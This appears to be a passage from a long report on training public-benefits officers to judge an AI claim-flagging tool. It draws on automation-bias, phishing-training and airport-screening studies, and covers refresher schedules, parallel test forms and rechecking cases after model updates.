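|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% |
| No | Yes | 76% | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 83% |

Trainees who first saw the AI during the test were right more often than those who worked without it, but they caught fewer cancers. Trainees who had already seen it in the workshop did not have this drop in detection. This suggests that a short introduction with ten cases can help prevent errors of omission.

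The workshop mainly improved the trainees' use of good advice. Those who had trained with the AI departed from its correct outputs 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who hadn't. The effect on how they handled wrong outputs is less clear, partly because the AI was wrong on only five of the 30 scans at the standard cut-off. The office's answer step shows trainees when the AI fails, which no part of the workshop was designed to do.

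In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI for only the first 15 scans and the other never had it. On the last 15 scans, which both groups read without the AI, the first group was right 88% of the time and the second 78%. People can therefore learn from deciding cases alongside a tool, even when its predictions are unconfirmed. But this AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. A benefits officer who learned from flags in the same way would have much less reliable guidance, because six in ten flags are wrong, so the session has to reveal the checked answer as well as the output.

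Shared training can also lead people to make the same mistakes. The researchers calculated how well groups of three trainees would do if they decided by majority vote. When working without the AI, groups that had trained with it scored 6.4 points lower than they would have if their members' errors were independent. For groups that had trained without it, the gap was 5.1 points. The difference is small, but it is a reason to train appeals officers partly on cases the first officers haven't seen, so that they bring a fresh view to appeals.

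### Decisions without a clean answer

A payslip can show whether a worker earned £900 a month, but it is harder to establish whether two people who share a house live as a couple. Child-protection workers face harder questions still. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate, with the help of a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The score predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home within two years (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*). If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor must go through an override process to leave the report uninvestigated.

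Staff told the researchers that they had received little training on the model. It predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years, while staff look mainly at whether the child is safe now. A child who stays at home may still have been in danger, and the county may remove a child unnecessarily. Checking each decision against whether the child was removed would therefore reward staff for predicting removal instead of judging current safety.

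*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging how people use a tool by their reasoning. The goal, which it calls critical use, is to weigh an AI prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks. For example, a hotline worker might learn from the caller that a grandmother has moved in to look after the child. The worker uses the score critically if they consider whether that fact makes the prediction less relevant, whatever they then decide.

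A randomised online experiment tested training for critical use in child-maltreatment screening. Novices practised making decisions with AI predictions, faster than real work would allow and with no real child at risk. As they practised, their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their explanations for their decisions showed that they had used the written narratives of the cases, which the AI model didn't have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

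This is the closest experiment to own-case training in a setting where the right answer is disputed. It suggests that people can learn from cases to use information the tool doesn't have, which is a premise of own-case training. But resembling experienced workers doesn't prove that the novices made better decisions, because experienced workers may share a bias. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a real child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than others to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other recorded details were similar. Less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely. A novice who learns to disagree with the tool as senior workers do might protect more children, or might put more families through needless investigations.

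A more demanding experiment would measure how the training affects what happens to the children, for example by comparing how many later go to hospital with injuries. Training experiments should also involve more working staff. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies of reliance they reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers. Experienced staff may respond differently because they have knowledge to draw on and habits to unlearn.

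Reminding staff that they have information the tool lacks may not be enough. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such reminders in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022). The reminders changed how people combined the missing information with the model's output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions. Two later experiments by De-Arteaga and Holstein had similarly mixed results, according to CASMI's *Outcomes*, a list of publications from an AI safety research centre. People also need to know how much weight to give the extra information, which they can't learn from a reminder.

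The benefits office therefore has to change the answer step for claims about couples. Officers could compare their reasons with those of two experienced colleagues who decided the claim independently, preferably two who disagreed, and then hear what facts emerged later. The trainer should correct anyone who misread the evidence or misunderstood the rules, but shouldn't mark a decision wrong just because a senior colleague would have decided differently.

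### How sessions go wrong

Officers will look for clues to the answer. If every session has one wrong flag, one right flag, one missed claim and one rightly unflagged claim, officers can work out the last answer by elimination. A trainer who asks "are you sure?" only when someone is wrong also gives the answer away. The office can avoid this by varying the mix between sessions, asking the same questions about every claim, and removing documents that arrived only because a claimant appealed.

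Too many dramatic failures can do more harm than a few obvious clues. Bahner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even a single failure sharply reduced people's trust in an automated system. In *To Err Is AI!*, practice on hotel reviews similarly reduced reliance. The trainer should repeat the true error rates at the end. The trainer should also spend as long on an officer who rejected a good flag as on one who accepted a bad flag, or officers will conclude that only one of these mistakes matters.

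A supervisor's presence can also undermine the exercise. If the supervisor speaks first, junior officers may defer to the supervisor instead of the tool and learn nothing about judging for themselves. Being watched may also change how they use the tool. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered questions, saw an AI system's recommendations and then gave final answers. They accepted about 14% fewer recommendations when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. Officers may similarly override the tool to look independent in front of a supervisor, then go back to following it at their desks.

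Written decisions help with both problems, because officers commit themselves before anyone speaks. The trainer can collect them without names and read out two that disagree. The most junior officer should then speak first and the supervisor last. Ideally, the trainer doesn't manage anyone in the room.

The most common failure may be running out of time. Reading and arguing about a claim tend to overrun and cut into the last five minutes, when officers learn the answer and write their rule. An officer who leaves before then has practised a mistake without learning that it was one. A trainer who is running late should drop the fourth claim and finish the third.

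## Short recurring refreshers

The benefits office could add refreshers, which are short sessions repeated at intervals, to keep the training from wearing off once officers return to real claims. Whether they are worth the time depends on how quickly the effect of training fades, whether repetition restores it, and whether repetition changes how people override a tool.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether recurring refreshers change how people override an AI system. The evidence for them comes from studies of how the effects of training fade and are restored in other work, such as searching luggage and spotting fraudulent emails.

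### How quickly training fades

People lose accuracy within months if they stop using a skill. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, found that half of the gain in accuracy was lost after about 6.5 months without use. Gains in speed took about 13 months to halve, so people may still work fast after their accuracy has dropped. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues had already found substantial losses in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), but from only 189 results.

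The newer figures cover skills with a physical component, while benefits officers mostly read and reason. Officers also decide claims every day, so they don't stop using their skills altogether. But they get little useful practice at spotting missed claims, because an officer who pays one rarely finds out that it was missed.

A study of phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into opening harmful links or attachments) comes closer to an officer's task. In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) followed employees of a German state surveying office after a three-to-four-hour tutorial, part of which dealt with phishing. Each time, they asked a different group to sort 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing.

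They measured discrimination with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of phishing emails a person identified, F is the share of genuine emails the person wrongly called phishing, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Someone who identifies 80% of the phishing emails and wrongly calls 20% of the genuine ones phishing scores about 1.7. Calling every email phishing doesn't raise the score, because F rises along with H.

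The average score was 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 straight after it and 1.60 four months later. At six and eight months, trained employees no longer did significantly better than the untrained group. *Phishing awareness and education*, a follow-up by Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, still found a significant effect at five months. The groups in the original study had only 34 to 72 members, so a small benefit could have lasted beyond six months without being detected.

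### Whether repetition restores it

Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave other employees one of four reminders and tested them immediately. Three covered the tutorial's phishing content, as a text, a video or a pair of interactive examples, and took roughly eight minutes. The fourth was a shortened text that took about three minutes. The researchers tested some of the same people again at month 12.

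| Reminder at month 6 | d′ straight after | d′ at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Interactive examples | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| Full text | 1.61 | 1.93 |

All of these scores are significantly higher than the employees' average of 1.11 before the tutorial. The short text produced no significant improvement, so a reminder can be too brief to work. The paper recommends the video and the interactive examples, although the full text did about as well at month 12.

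Eight minutes of repetition thus seems to recover much of what a half-day tutorial achieved. However, the month-12 figures come from only 12 to 17 people per reminder, and two of the three scores rose without further training, which suggests that chance or the keenness of those who came back affected the scores. The reported comparisons are also with untrained employees, not with people who attended the tutorial but received no reminder. The text and the interactive examples made people more likely to call any email phishing, while the video had no significant such effect.

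Research on misinformation gives weaker support. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments. In the first, people read a message that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate science. Its protective effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first and 0.28 after 29 days. Among people who reread the message after about eight days, the effect at day 29 was 0.48, but the difference from 0.28 was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, which used a game instead of a message, the effect was no longer significant after nine days, and the results for a repeat game were inconclusive.

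The five experiments had 11,759 participants in total, and the researchers conclude that boosters can help. The experiments measured what people believed or which posts they found reliable, and did not test how people decide claims with a tool. The most useful finding for trainers is that memory of the message predicted lasting resistance to misinformation better than motivation to resist it did. Rereading the message improved memory but not motivation. A refresher should therefore make officers recall how to settle a claim, for example by checking which months a payslip covers, instead of reminding them that mistakes are serious.

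### Twenty minutes a week at the airport

Airport security provides the strongest evidence that short, frequent practice can improve a difficult judgement. Screeners have a few seconds to decide from an X-ray image whether a bag needs a hand search. In two experiments at mid-size European airports, 372 screeners practised on a computer for about 20 minutes a week. About half used an adaptive program, which started with easy images and showed harder ones as each screener improved. The others used one of two conventional programs, which had fewer images and did not adapt to the screener.

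All the screeners took the same 256-image test at the start, after three months and after six. Half the images contained a prohibited item such as a gun, knife or bomb. At three months, the adaptive groups were ahead of the conventional groups by about one standard deviation in d′ at both airports, and they had improved further by six months. One conventional program produced no measurable improvement and the other only a small one, so 20 minutes of training a week does not guarantee improvement.

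The details are encouraging for training on missed claims. Screeners were initially much worse at finding bombs than guns, but after six months with the adaptive program they found both equally well. They almost never see a bomb at work, so they had more to gain from practice. They also got better at finding items that weren't in the program but resembled ones that were. Their detection of knives improved least, possibly because knives are small and have few distinctive features.

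These experiments have weaknesses too. The researchers don't report assigning screeners to programs at random, although the groups had similar scores at the start. The test was built into the adaptive program and looked much like its exercises, which may have helped the screeners who used that program every week.

Two studies without a comparison group suggest what kind of improvement to expect. *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* (Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues) followed 97 screeners for about eight months. Their gain came mainly from catching more prohibited items, with less change in false alarms. *The role of recurrent CBT for increasing aviation security screeners' visual knowledge* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) tested 334 screeners before and after two years of practice. Average detection sensitivity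 (d′) rose by 85% on a test of knowing what prohibited items look like, but by only 23% on a test of finding familiar weapons in cluttered bags or at odd angles. By analogy, refreshers may do more to teach officers which evidence matters than to help them find it in a messy file.

The largest study followed 5,717 screeners for four years and tested them every year. Those who practised more with the adaptive program did better, and individual screeners improved with practice in all four item categories. But nobody assigned the amount of practice at random. Conscientious screeners may have practised more and also learned more from their ordinary work, so the study can't show how much of the improvement practice caused.

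None of these studies tested how people judge an AI system. The screeners learned to detect objects, which resembles searching an unflagged claim for undeclared income, but they didn't learn to weigh a flag against other evidence. No group stopped practising and started again, so the results show that continuous practice builds a skill but don't show whether an occasional session restores it after a break.

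Screeners also get far more practice. A screener sees 150 to 300 images in a 20-minute session, or at least 3,900 in six months of weekly sessions. A benefits officer who does one 12-minute refresher a month has time for one claim per session, or six in six months. The airport results are a good argument for frequent practice with immediate answers, but not for expecting a similar improvement from six claims.

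### Fictional cases in real work

Airports also give screeners practice during their shifts through threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the item were real. The software then reveals that it was fictional, or that the screener missed it. The screening studies above tested separate practice sessions, so they don't show how much projection adds.

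The benefits office could do something similar with seeded cases, which are claims with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones. Suppose an officer decides 200 claims a month. About 180 are unflagged, and two of those contain a serious error. If the office adds two seeded claims that the tool missed, the officer sees twice as many missed errors and learns the answer to at least half of them. Officers would practise with a full queue and the tool's output in view, which a training room can't reproduce.

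To seed a claim, the office takes a disguised case from its case bank, shows it with the tool's original output and lets the officer decide. The computer system must then stop any payment or letter and show the officer the answer straight away. The claim must also stay out of the office's statistics and any data used to retrain the tool. Officers often phone an employer or write to a claimant, which they can't do for a disguised case. The office should therefore seed only claims that officers can decide from the file alone, or have a colleague play the employer or claimant.

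Some of the seeded claims should be ones the tool got right, as in a training set. The office should start with only one or two seeded claims a month, because in Epping and colleagues' blood-cell experiments the mix of cases with feedback affected the rest of people's work.

Officers should know that the office seeds claims, though not which ones, and that their results won't count in performance reviews. Otherwise they may feel that the office is trying to catch them out. At ten minutes per claim, two seeded claims a month take 20 minutes of each officer's time, more than a 12-minute refresher.

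### Simulated phishing emails

Many employers already use a kind of seeded case when they send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. The largest recent trial of this method had disappointing results.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing at a large Californian healthcare organisation with 19,789 employees. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message when they clicked. The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than in the control group. Click rates varied far more between emails, from about 2% of recipients for the least convincing to 31% for the most convincing.

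Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had completed it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it many months earlier. If the course had a strong effect that faded over the year, recent trainees should have done better. The result doesn't prove the course was useless, because there was no group that had never taken it.

The researchers offer two explanations for the small benefit of the training pages. First, only people who clicked received training. About a tenth of the staff clicked in a typical month, although 56% clicked at least once during the eight months. Second, most people who reached a training page ignored it. More than half of the visits lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions.

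People who finished an interactive session, which asked them questions about an example email, later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received that training but didn't finish it. With each additional session of static pages that people completed, their odds of clicking rose by about 19%. People chose whether to finish, so these differences may partly reflect who they were. Also, only people who kept clicking could complete several sessions.

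Evaluations of refreshers should also measure both kinds of mistake. In their trial, Ho and colleagues counted clicks on phishing emails but not how often people ignored genuine ones, so an employee who stopped opening any links would have counted as a success.

Reinheimer and colleagues found much larger effects than Ho and colleagues did, probably in part because their participants knew they were looking for phishing and had nothing else to do. Ho and colleagues observed people who were busy with other work. An officer who can spot a wrong output in a refresher may likewise miss one on a busy afternoon. The office can at least avoid the trial's practical failings by giving the refresher to everyone, setting aside time for it, and requiring a decision instead of a click on "I have read this".

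### What happens between sessions

An officer who completes one practice claim a month also decides 200 real ones with the tool, and those may influence the officer more. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports six studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness over three sessions. They made an estimate, saw an AI system's advice and could then revise their answer. Over time, even the estimates they made before seeing the advice moved closer to it.

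*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, an earlier conference paper by Lee, Woo and colleagues, describes two experiments of this kind in more detail. The researchers had 257 business students rate 30 companies over about two months. The students learned how accurate they had been only at the end of each ten-company session. Their first estimates converged on the AI's advice when they saw only the company's data, but not when they also saw its credit score from the previous year.

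Moving towards the AI helped these participants because it was more accurate than they were. *The Confidence Equation*, a summary by the researchers published by the Journal of Management Studies, reports that accuracy rose with experience and that people never deferred to the AI completely. Experience could have a worse effect in the benefits office, where officers who learn to think like the tool may adopt its mistakes about seasonal workers and stop looking for the errors it misses.

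A trainer could easily miss this drift. If months of use have already shaped an officer's first decision, comparing it with the second won't reveal the tool's influence. In refreshers, the trainer should compare first decisions with the answer key and look for officers who increasingly make the tool's mistakes on their own.

The credit-rating studies tested repeated use, not refreshers, so they can't show whether a monthly session would prevent the drift. The researchers recommend training that lets people experience both cases where the AI excels and cases where human judgement adds something. Confirmed answers in daily work might help more than either a monthly session or this training. If the office told officers the outcome of every appeal and audit on their own claims, officers would learn something from the 200 real claims as well as the practice one.

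### Calendar or event

An office can hold refreshers at fixed intervals or when something changes. Fixed intervals guard against forgetting and slow drift, which no particular event reveals. But a new version of the tool may arrive between scheduled dates, and officers who wait five months for the next session may apply an outdated lesson in the meantime.

| Trigger | Claims to practise on | Main difficulty |
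|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A mix of wrong flags, missed claims and right outputs | Staff may repeat lessons they don't need |
| New model or threshold | Old claims on which the new version gives a different output | Nobody yet knows what new mistakes it will make in live work |
| New benefit rule | Old claims that the new rule would decide differently | Reviewers must first revise the answer key |
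| Cluster of errors | Several claims with the same error, and similar claims without it | Someone has to notice the cluster |

Before a new model goes live, the system owner can run it on the case bank and pick out the claims where its output differs from the old model's. Some changes will be improvements, and officers need to practise trusting those too. Officers should have a refresher before they first use the new model and another a month or two later, once the office has confirmed some of the new model's live errors.

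Clusters are harder to define. The office's random audit of 45 unflagged claims a month finds one missed error every two months on average. By chance alone, it would find two or more in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year, and three or more in about 1.4%, or once in six years. Three in a month is therefore a sensible trigger for an extra refresher. Two could also justify a refresher if they have the same cause, such as a type of rent payment on which the tool receives no data.

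A refresher is the wrong response to some clusters. If the tool starts flagging every cannery worker because of a faulty data feed, the system owner should have the feed repaired or suspend the tool. Training 60 people to work around a fault costs more than fixing it, and they will have to unlearn the workaround once the fault is fixed.

### Cost and a suggested schedule

In a larger benefits office with 60 officers, a 12-minute monthly refresher would take 144 hours of staff time a year (12 minutes × 12 months × 60 people), while one three-hour session for each officer would take 180 hours. Either would be in addition to the first course. At 15 minutes per claim, with some time for an introduction, the long session would cover about 11 claims, while the monthly refreshers would cover 12. The office would have to prepare about the same number of cases either way.

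Interruptions could easily cancel out the 36 hours saved. If officers lose three minutes each time they stop work and start again, the office loses 36 hours a year to 12 interruptions, compared with three hours for a single session. A long session also leaves more time for discussion. The better argument for monthly refreshers is that officers never go a whole year without practice, which matters because the phishing tutorial's effect had faded within about six months.

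Research on forgetting alone would support a refresher every four to six months. Monthly sessions make sense because 12 minutes is enough for only one claim, and officers need practice with several kinds. In Bahner and colleagues' simulator experiments, practice with one kind of failure did little to protect people against another. If every three months included one wrong flag, one missed claim and one right output, in varying order, officers would see each kind again before they had much time to forget the last example.

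The following schedule is a judgement based on this indirect evidence, and nobody has tested it:

- **First six months after the course:** one claim a month, which officers work through alone on screen, following the same steps as in the first sessions.
- **At six months:** a short test on claims that officers haven't seen. If they do as well as they did straight after the course, the office can move to one claim every two months. If not, it should keep the monthly refreshers and change their content.
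- **After a new model, a new rule or a cluster of errors:** an extra refresher within two weeks, or before the change takes effect if the office knows about it in advance. It replaces the next scheduled one.
- **After three months or more away from the tool:** one wrong flag and one missed claim before the officer decides real claims again.
- **Seeded claims:** one or two a month, once the office can reliably stop them from reaching a real claimant and staff have accepted the rules. The office can then hold fewer separate refreshers.

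Managers should schedule the 12 minutes as working time and reduce that day's target for claims. If the queue is too long for that in a particular month, it is better to cancel the refresher and record that it didn't happen. Otherwise officers will click through it in ten seconds, as most of the hospital staff did, and the office will record them as trained when they weren't.

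## Keeping the training the same from one group to the next

A benefits office that hires throughout the year may train one group of officers in March and another in September, with a different trainer each time. The training is repeatable if both groups work through equivalent cases, follow the same procedure and have to meet the same standard. The cases can't stay identical, because the March group may pass on the answers, and the supplier may have changed the tool by September.

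### What stays fixed

| Element | What every group gets | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The same list of things an officer must be able to do | The job changes |
| Case template | The same fields in the same order | The office needs a new field |
| Trainer's script | The same timetable, questions and permitted hints | A trial shows that another way works better |
| Answer key | One agreed answer per case, with reasons | A benefit rule changes or new evidence emerges |
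| Pass standard | The same marks for the same result | The office decides that the standard is too low or too high |
| Cases | The same mix of types and difficulty | The tool or the work changes, or too many people know the answers |

The first five should change only when someone decides to change them and gives the new edition a version number, but the cases will change all the time.

The pass standard should include a minimum score for each type of case as well as an overall mark. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, published in July 2026, accepts 80% as the pass mark for written exams at nuclear plants. Suppose the benefits office used 80% for a test with five claims the tool wrongly flagged, five with errors it missed, five it rightly flagged and five it rightly left alone. An officer could overlook four of the five errors the tool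 missed and still pass with 16 out of 20. A better standard would be 16 out of 20 overall and at least three out of five for each type.

### A case card

Each case in the bank needs a card that records where the case came from and which version of the tool produced the output. The card for the cannery worker whom the tool wrongly flagged might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | 041, version 3 |
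| Use | Training only, never in a test |
| Objective | Clear a wrongly flagged claim and cite the evidence |
| Model version | 2.4 |
| Score and threshold | 0.71; the tool flagged claims above 0.60 |
| Policy in force | Seasonal earnings rule, April 2025 edition: spread a lump sum over the months in which the worker earned it |
| Data the tool received | Monthly pay totals from employers, without the dates each payment covers |
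| Evidence in the file | Claim form, contract, payslip for 1 April to 30 September |
| Officer's decision | Refused the claim |
| Later information | The cannery confirmed on appeal that the £5,400 covered six months |
| Answer key | No error; a careful officer could have established this from the payslip |
| Look-alike case | 042, a cannery worker with an undeclared bar job |
| Groups that have used it | March 2026 |
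| Last recheck | Model version 2.5, May 2026: still flagged |

The model version, the threshold and the policy have separate entries because each can change without the others. If the office raised the threshold to 0.75, the tool would no longer flag this claim, and the system owner could see that from the card without running the model again. If parliament decided that a lump sum counts in the month the worker receives it, the flag would become correct and the answer would reverse, with no change to the tool.

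### Two test forms and the cases they share

Officers who take the same test twice may remember the answers, so the office needs two tests, form A and form B, that measure the same skills with different cases. Testing specialists call these parallel forms. Giving both forms the same number of wrong flags and missed errors is easy, but making them equally difficult is hard, because nobody knows how hard a claim is until people have tried it. The usual way to check their difficulty is to put some of the same cases, called anchor cases, on both forms.

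Suppose 60 officers take form A straight after their course and form B six months later. Each form has 20 claims, ten of which are anchor cases.

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 claims | 70% | 78% |
| The 10 anchor cases | 60% | 61% |
| The 10 other cases | 80% | 95% |

The total score rose by eight points, but the officers hardly improved on the anchor cases, which stayed the same, so most of the gain probably reflects easier cases on form B. Some of it could still be real, because even with 600 answers to the anchor cases on each occasion, chance alone could move the anchor score by five or six points in either direction. For a team of ten officers, the margin would be about 14 points, too wide to rule out a real eight-point gain.

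Anchor cases should have the same mix of types as the whole form. If all ten were wrong flags, and the officers had got better only at finding missed errors, the anchor score would not show the improvement.

Anchor cases can also mislead if officers remember them. An officer who recalls the answer will get it right the second time without judging any better. If the anchor score jumps while the score on the other cases barely moves, memory or a leaked answer is a more likely explanation than better judgement. The office can reduce the problem by not discussing the anchor cases after the first test. But officers learn from going over their mistakes, and under the NRC's draft, trainers are expected to review missed questions with trainees after an exam. A reasonable compromise is to go through the other ten cases and leave the anchor cases undiscussed.

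### Four tests in four different orders

An office can also give the tests to different people in different orders, so that an easier test isn't mistaken for progress. Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) did this in *Evaluation of CBT for increasing threat detection performance in X-ray screening* with 72 airport screeners who were learning to find bombs in images of luggage.

Eight expert screeners first rated the difficulty of 4,000 images, which the researchers used to build four tests of equal difficulty. A preliminary test helped them form four groups of similar ability. Each group then took all four tests over six months, in its own order:

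| | Dec–Jan | Feb–Mar | Mar–Apr | Apr–May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A | B | C | D |
| Second group | B | C | D | A |
| Third group | C | D | A | B |
| Fourth group | D | A | B | C |

Each test appears once in every row and every column, an arrangement called a Latin square. On each date, each group took a different test, so the average for that date covered all four tests. If test C had turned out to be easy, it would have raised the average on every date by about the same amount.

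The screeners trained on the bombs in each test only after taking it, so they had never seen those bombs before the test. Their average d′, the measure of discrimination used in the phishing studies, rose by 71% after about 28 training sessions of 20 minutes each. Easier tests or memorised images can't explain that rise, but growing familiarity with the test might explain some of it, since there was no untrained group for comparison.

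The benefits office could do the same with two forms. Half the officers would take form A first and the other half form B, and six months later they would swap. But both forms would be in circulation from the first day, so a leak would do more damage.

### How updates upset what users have learned

A more accurate version of a tool can lead to worse decisions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using an online game in which people sorted 150 objects as defective or sound with advice from an AI system. Players earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also choose to be given the correct answer, but earned nothing for it. The system was right 80% of the time and always failed on one kind of object, such as blue squares, so players made money by learning when to reject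 its advice.

Halfway through, the researchers raised the system's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the system now failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and these players did better than before. For others, it began to fail on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than those whose system had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its weak spots again.

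Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right outputs that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the benefits office tests a new version of its tool on the original 1,000 claims.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
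| Old version right | 900 | 30 | 930 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The new version makes fewer errors, and its compatibility score is 900/930, or about 97%. However, 30 of its 60 errors are on claims that the old version got right, and the officers have had no practice with those errors.

Real updates can be far less compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model predicted better overall but got right only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. A 25-fold increase in data is an extreme update, and a supplier's routine retraining should change less. They also showed that developers can penalise new errors during training, often with little loss of accuracy at first, so the office could reasonably ask its supplier for a compatibility score.

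More recent work suggests that staff may not notice an update unless someone tells them. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to find matches for American Civil War portraits with face-recognition software. In each of eight rounds, the software used one of two models at random. From the second round on, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous round, and they were right 49% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not.

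The two models should have been easy to tell apart, because the older one returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20, and participants could see these numbers when they compared the models. Someone who has used one tool every day for a year might do better than people who used it for eight rounds, but the office shouldn't count on that.

People may also keep relying on a system as they did before an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it less accurate. Other research, reviewed in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), found that people's earlier experience with a system strongly affects how much they rely on it. Pareek and colleagues, also cited in *Assessing Policy Updates*, found that even minimal notice of an update can help repair trust after failures. But an officer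 can't work out which old lessons to drop from a message that version 2.5 is now live.

### Rechecking the cases after an update

The office can find those lessons by following the same steps before each new version goes live:

1. The system owner runs every case in the bank through the new version, using the original data. The disguised file won't do, because a changed date or number of children could alter the score.
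2. The owner enters the new score and output on each card, and marks every case where the output has changed.
3. The people who maintain the case bank decide what to do with each case, as in the table below.
4. Everyone who learned a lesson that is now wrong gets new training. The cards show which groups used the case.

| Old output | New output | What happens to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | It stops serving as an example of an error, and officers use it to practise trusting the new output |
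| Right | Wrong | It goes into the first session on the new version |
| Wrong | Wrong | It stays, once someone has checked that the explanation of the error still holds |
| Right | Right | It stays |

Suppose version 2.6 receives the dates that each payment covers and no longer flags the cannery worker. Officers who learned to doubt flags on seasonal pay then need a session on the new version's flags, but officers who never used version 2.5 can skip it.

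An anchor case also has to be removed from the test if the system's output for it changes. An officer who sees a claim without a flag has a different task from one who saw the same claim with a flag, so their results aren't comparable.

To measure how much the tool has improved overall, the owner needs a random sample of recent claims with confirmed answers instead of the case bank. Some suppliers may refuse to let a customer test old cases on a new version, so the office should write test access, version numbers and advance notice of updates into the contract. If nobody can recheck a case, trainers can still use it to teach the benefit rules, but not to show how the tool behaves.

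### How nuclear plants and airlines learn from incidents

New cases should also come from mistakes in daily work. US nuclear plants must run continuous training programmes of at most two years each for their reactor operators. Under the federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the lectures must cover areas where exam results and the plant's own operating experience show a need.

Government inspectors check whether plants do this. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) instructs them to pick significant errors that operators made in the actual plant, then find out whether the plant considered training as a remedy, revised the training, and carried out the new training. They must also look at at least one problem for which the plant decided against more training, and judge whether that decision made sense.

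The benefits office could copy that last check, since more training won't repair a faulty data feed. Once a month, a supervisor, an appeals officer and someone who maintains the case bank could review the latest appeals and audits. For each serious error, they would record whether to add a case, hold a refresher, repair the tool or do nothing, and why.

Nuclear plants also review their training when equipment or procedures change. The NRC's draft calls for such a review after any design change that affects how staff operate or maintain equipment. Inspectors check that the training simulator behaves like the real plant, much as the benefits office has to check that its cases still match the tool.

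Aviation has similar rules. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training* lets airlines replace standard recurrent training with a programme that takes account of the hazards in their own operations. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, tells airlines in its guidance *AMC & GM to Part-ORO* (2022) to use both internal and external evidence when assessing risks for training on particular routes. This is a precedent for adding other organisations' cases to one's own.

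Incidents can change how people train as well as what they train on. Data from loss-of-control flights regularly show that the pilot at the controls was mentally impaired, while the other pilot often understood the situation better. EASA guidance therefore supports simulator training in which the second pilot takes over if the first doesn't respond to warnings. A benefits office might find that its worst errors happen when a supervisor approves a decision without opening the file, and decide to train officers and supervisors together.

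These documents set out what plants and airlines should do, and don't measure how many errors the practice prevents.

### Leaked answers

Officers who take a test in March will talk about it with colleagues who take it in April. The NRC's inspectors expect plants to prepare several versions of each exam, and versions used in different weeks of the same training cycle must share fewer than half of their questions. Forms A and B share ten of their 20 claims, one more than that limit would allow. This overlap is tolerable when one group takes the two forms six months apart, but groups tested in the same month should share fewer cases.

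Two other NRC rules would suit the office. People who write or check an exam can't have the same questions on their own exam. If someone fails, the second exam can't repeat a question exactly. For a written question, the plant has to change at least one relevant fact and one of the possible answers. If a test claim depended on a payslip for six months' wages, for example, the office could change the payslip so that the same sum covers a single month. An officer who has only memorised "the payslip clears the claimant" will get it wrong.

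### Trainers who drift apart

Trainers gradually develop their own habits. One may start to hint when an officer is about to make a mistake, and another may accept "tool wrong, claimant genuine" as a reason for an override. The script limits this, but the office also has to check that its trainers mark the same work in the same way.

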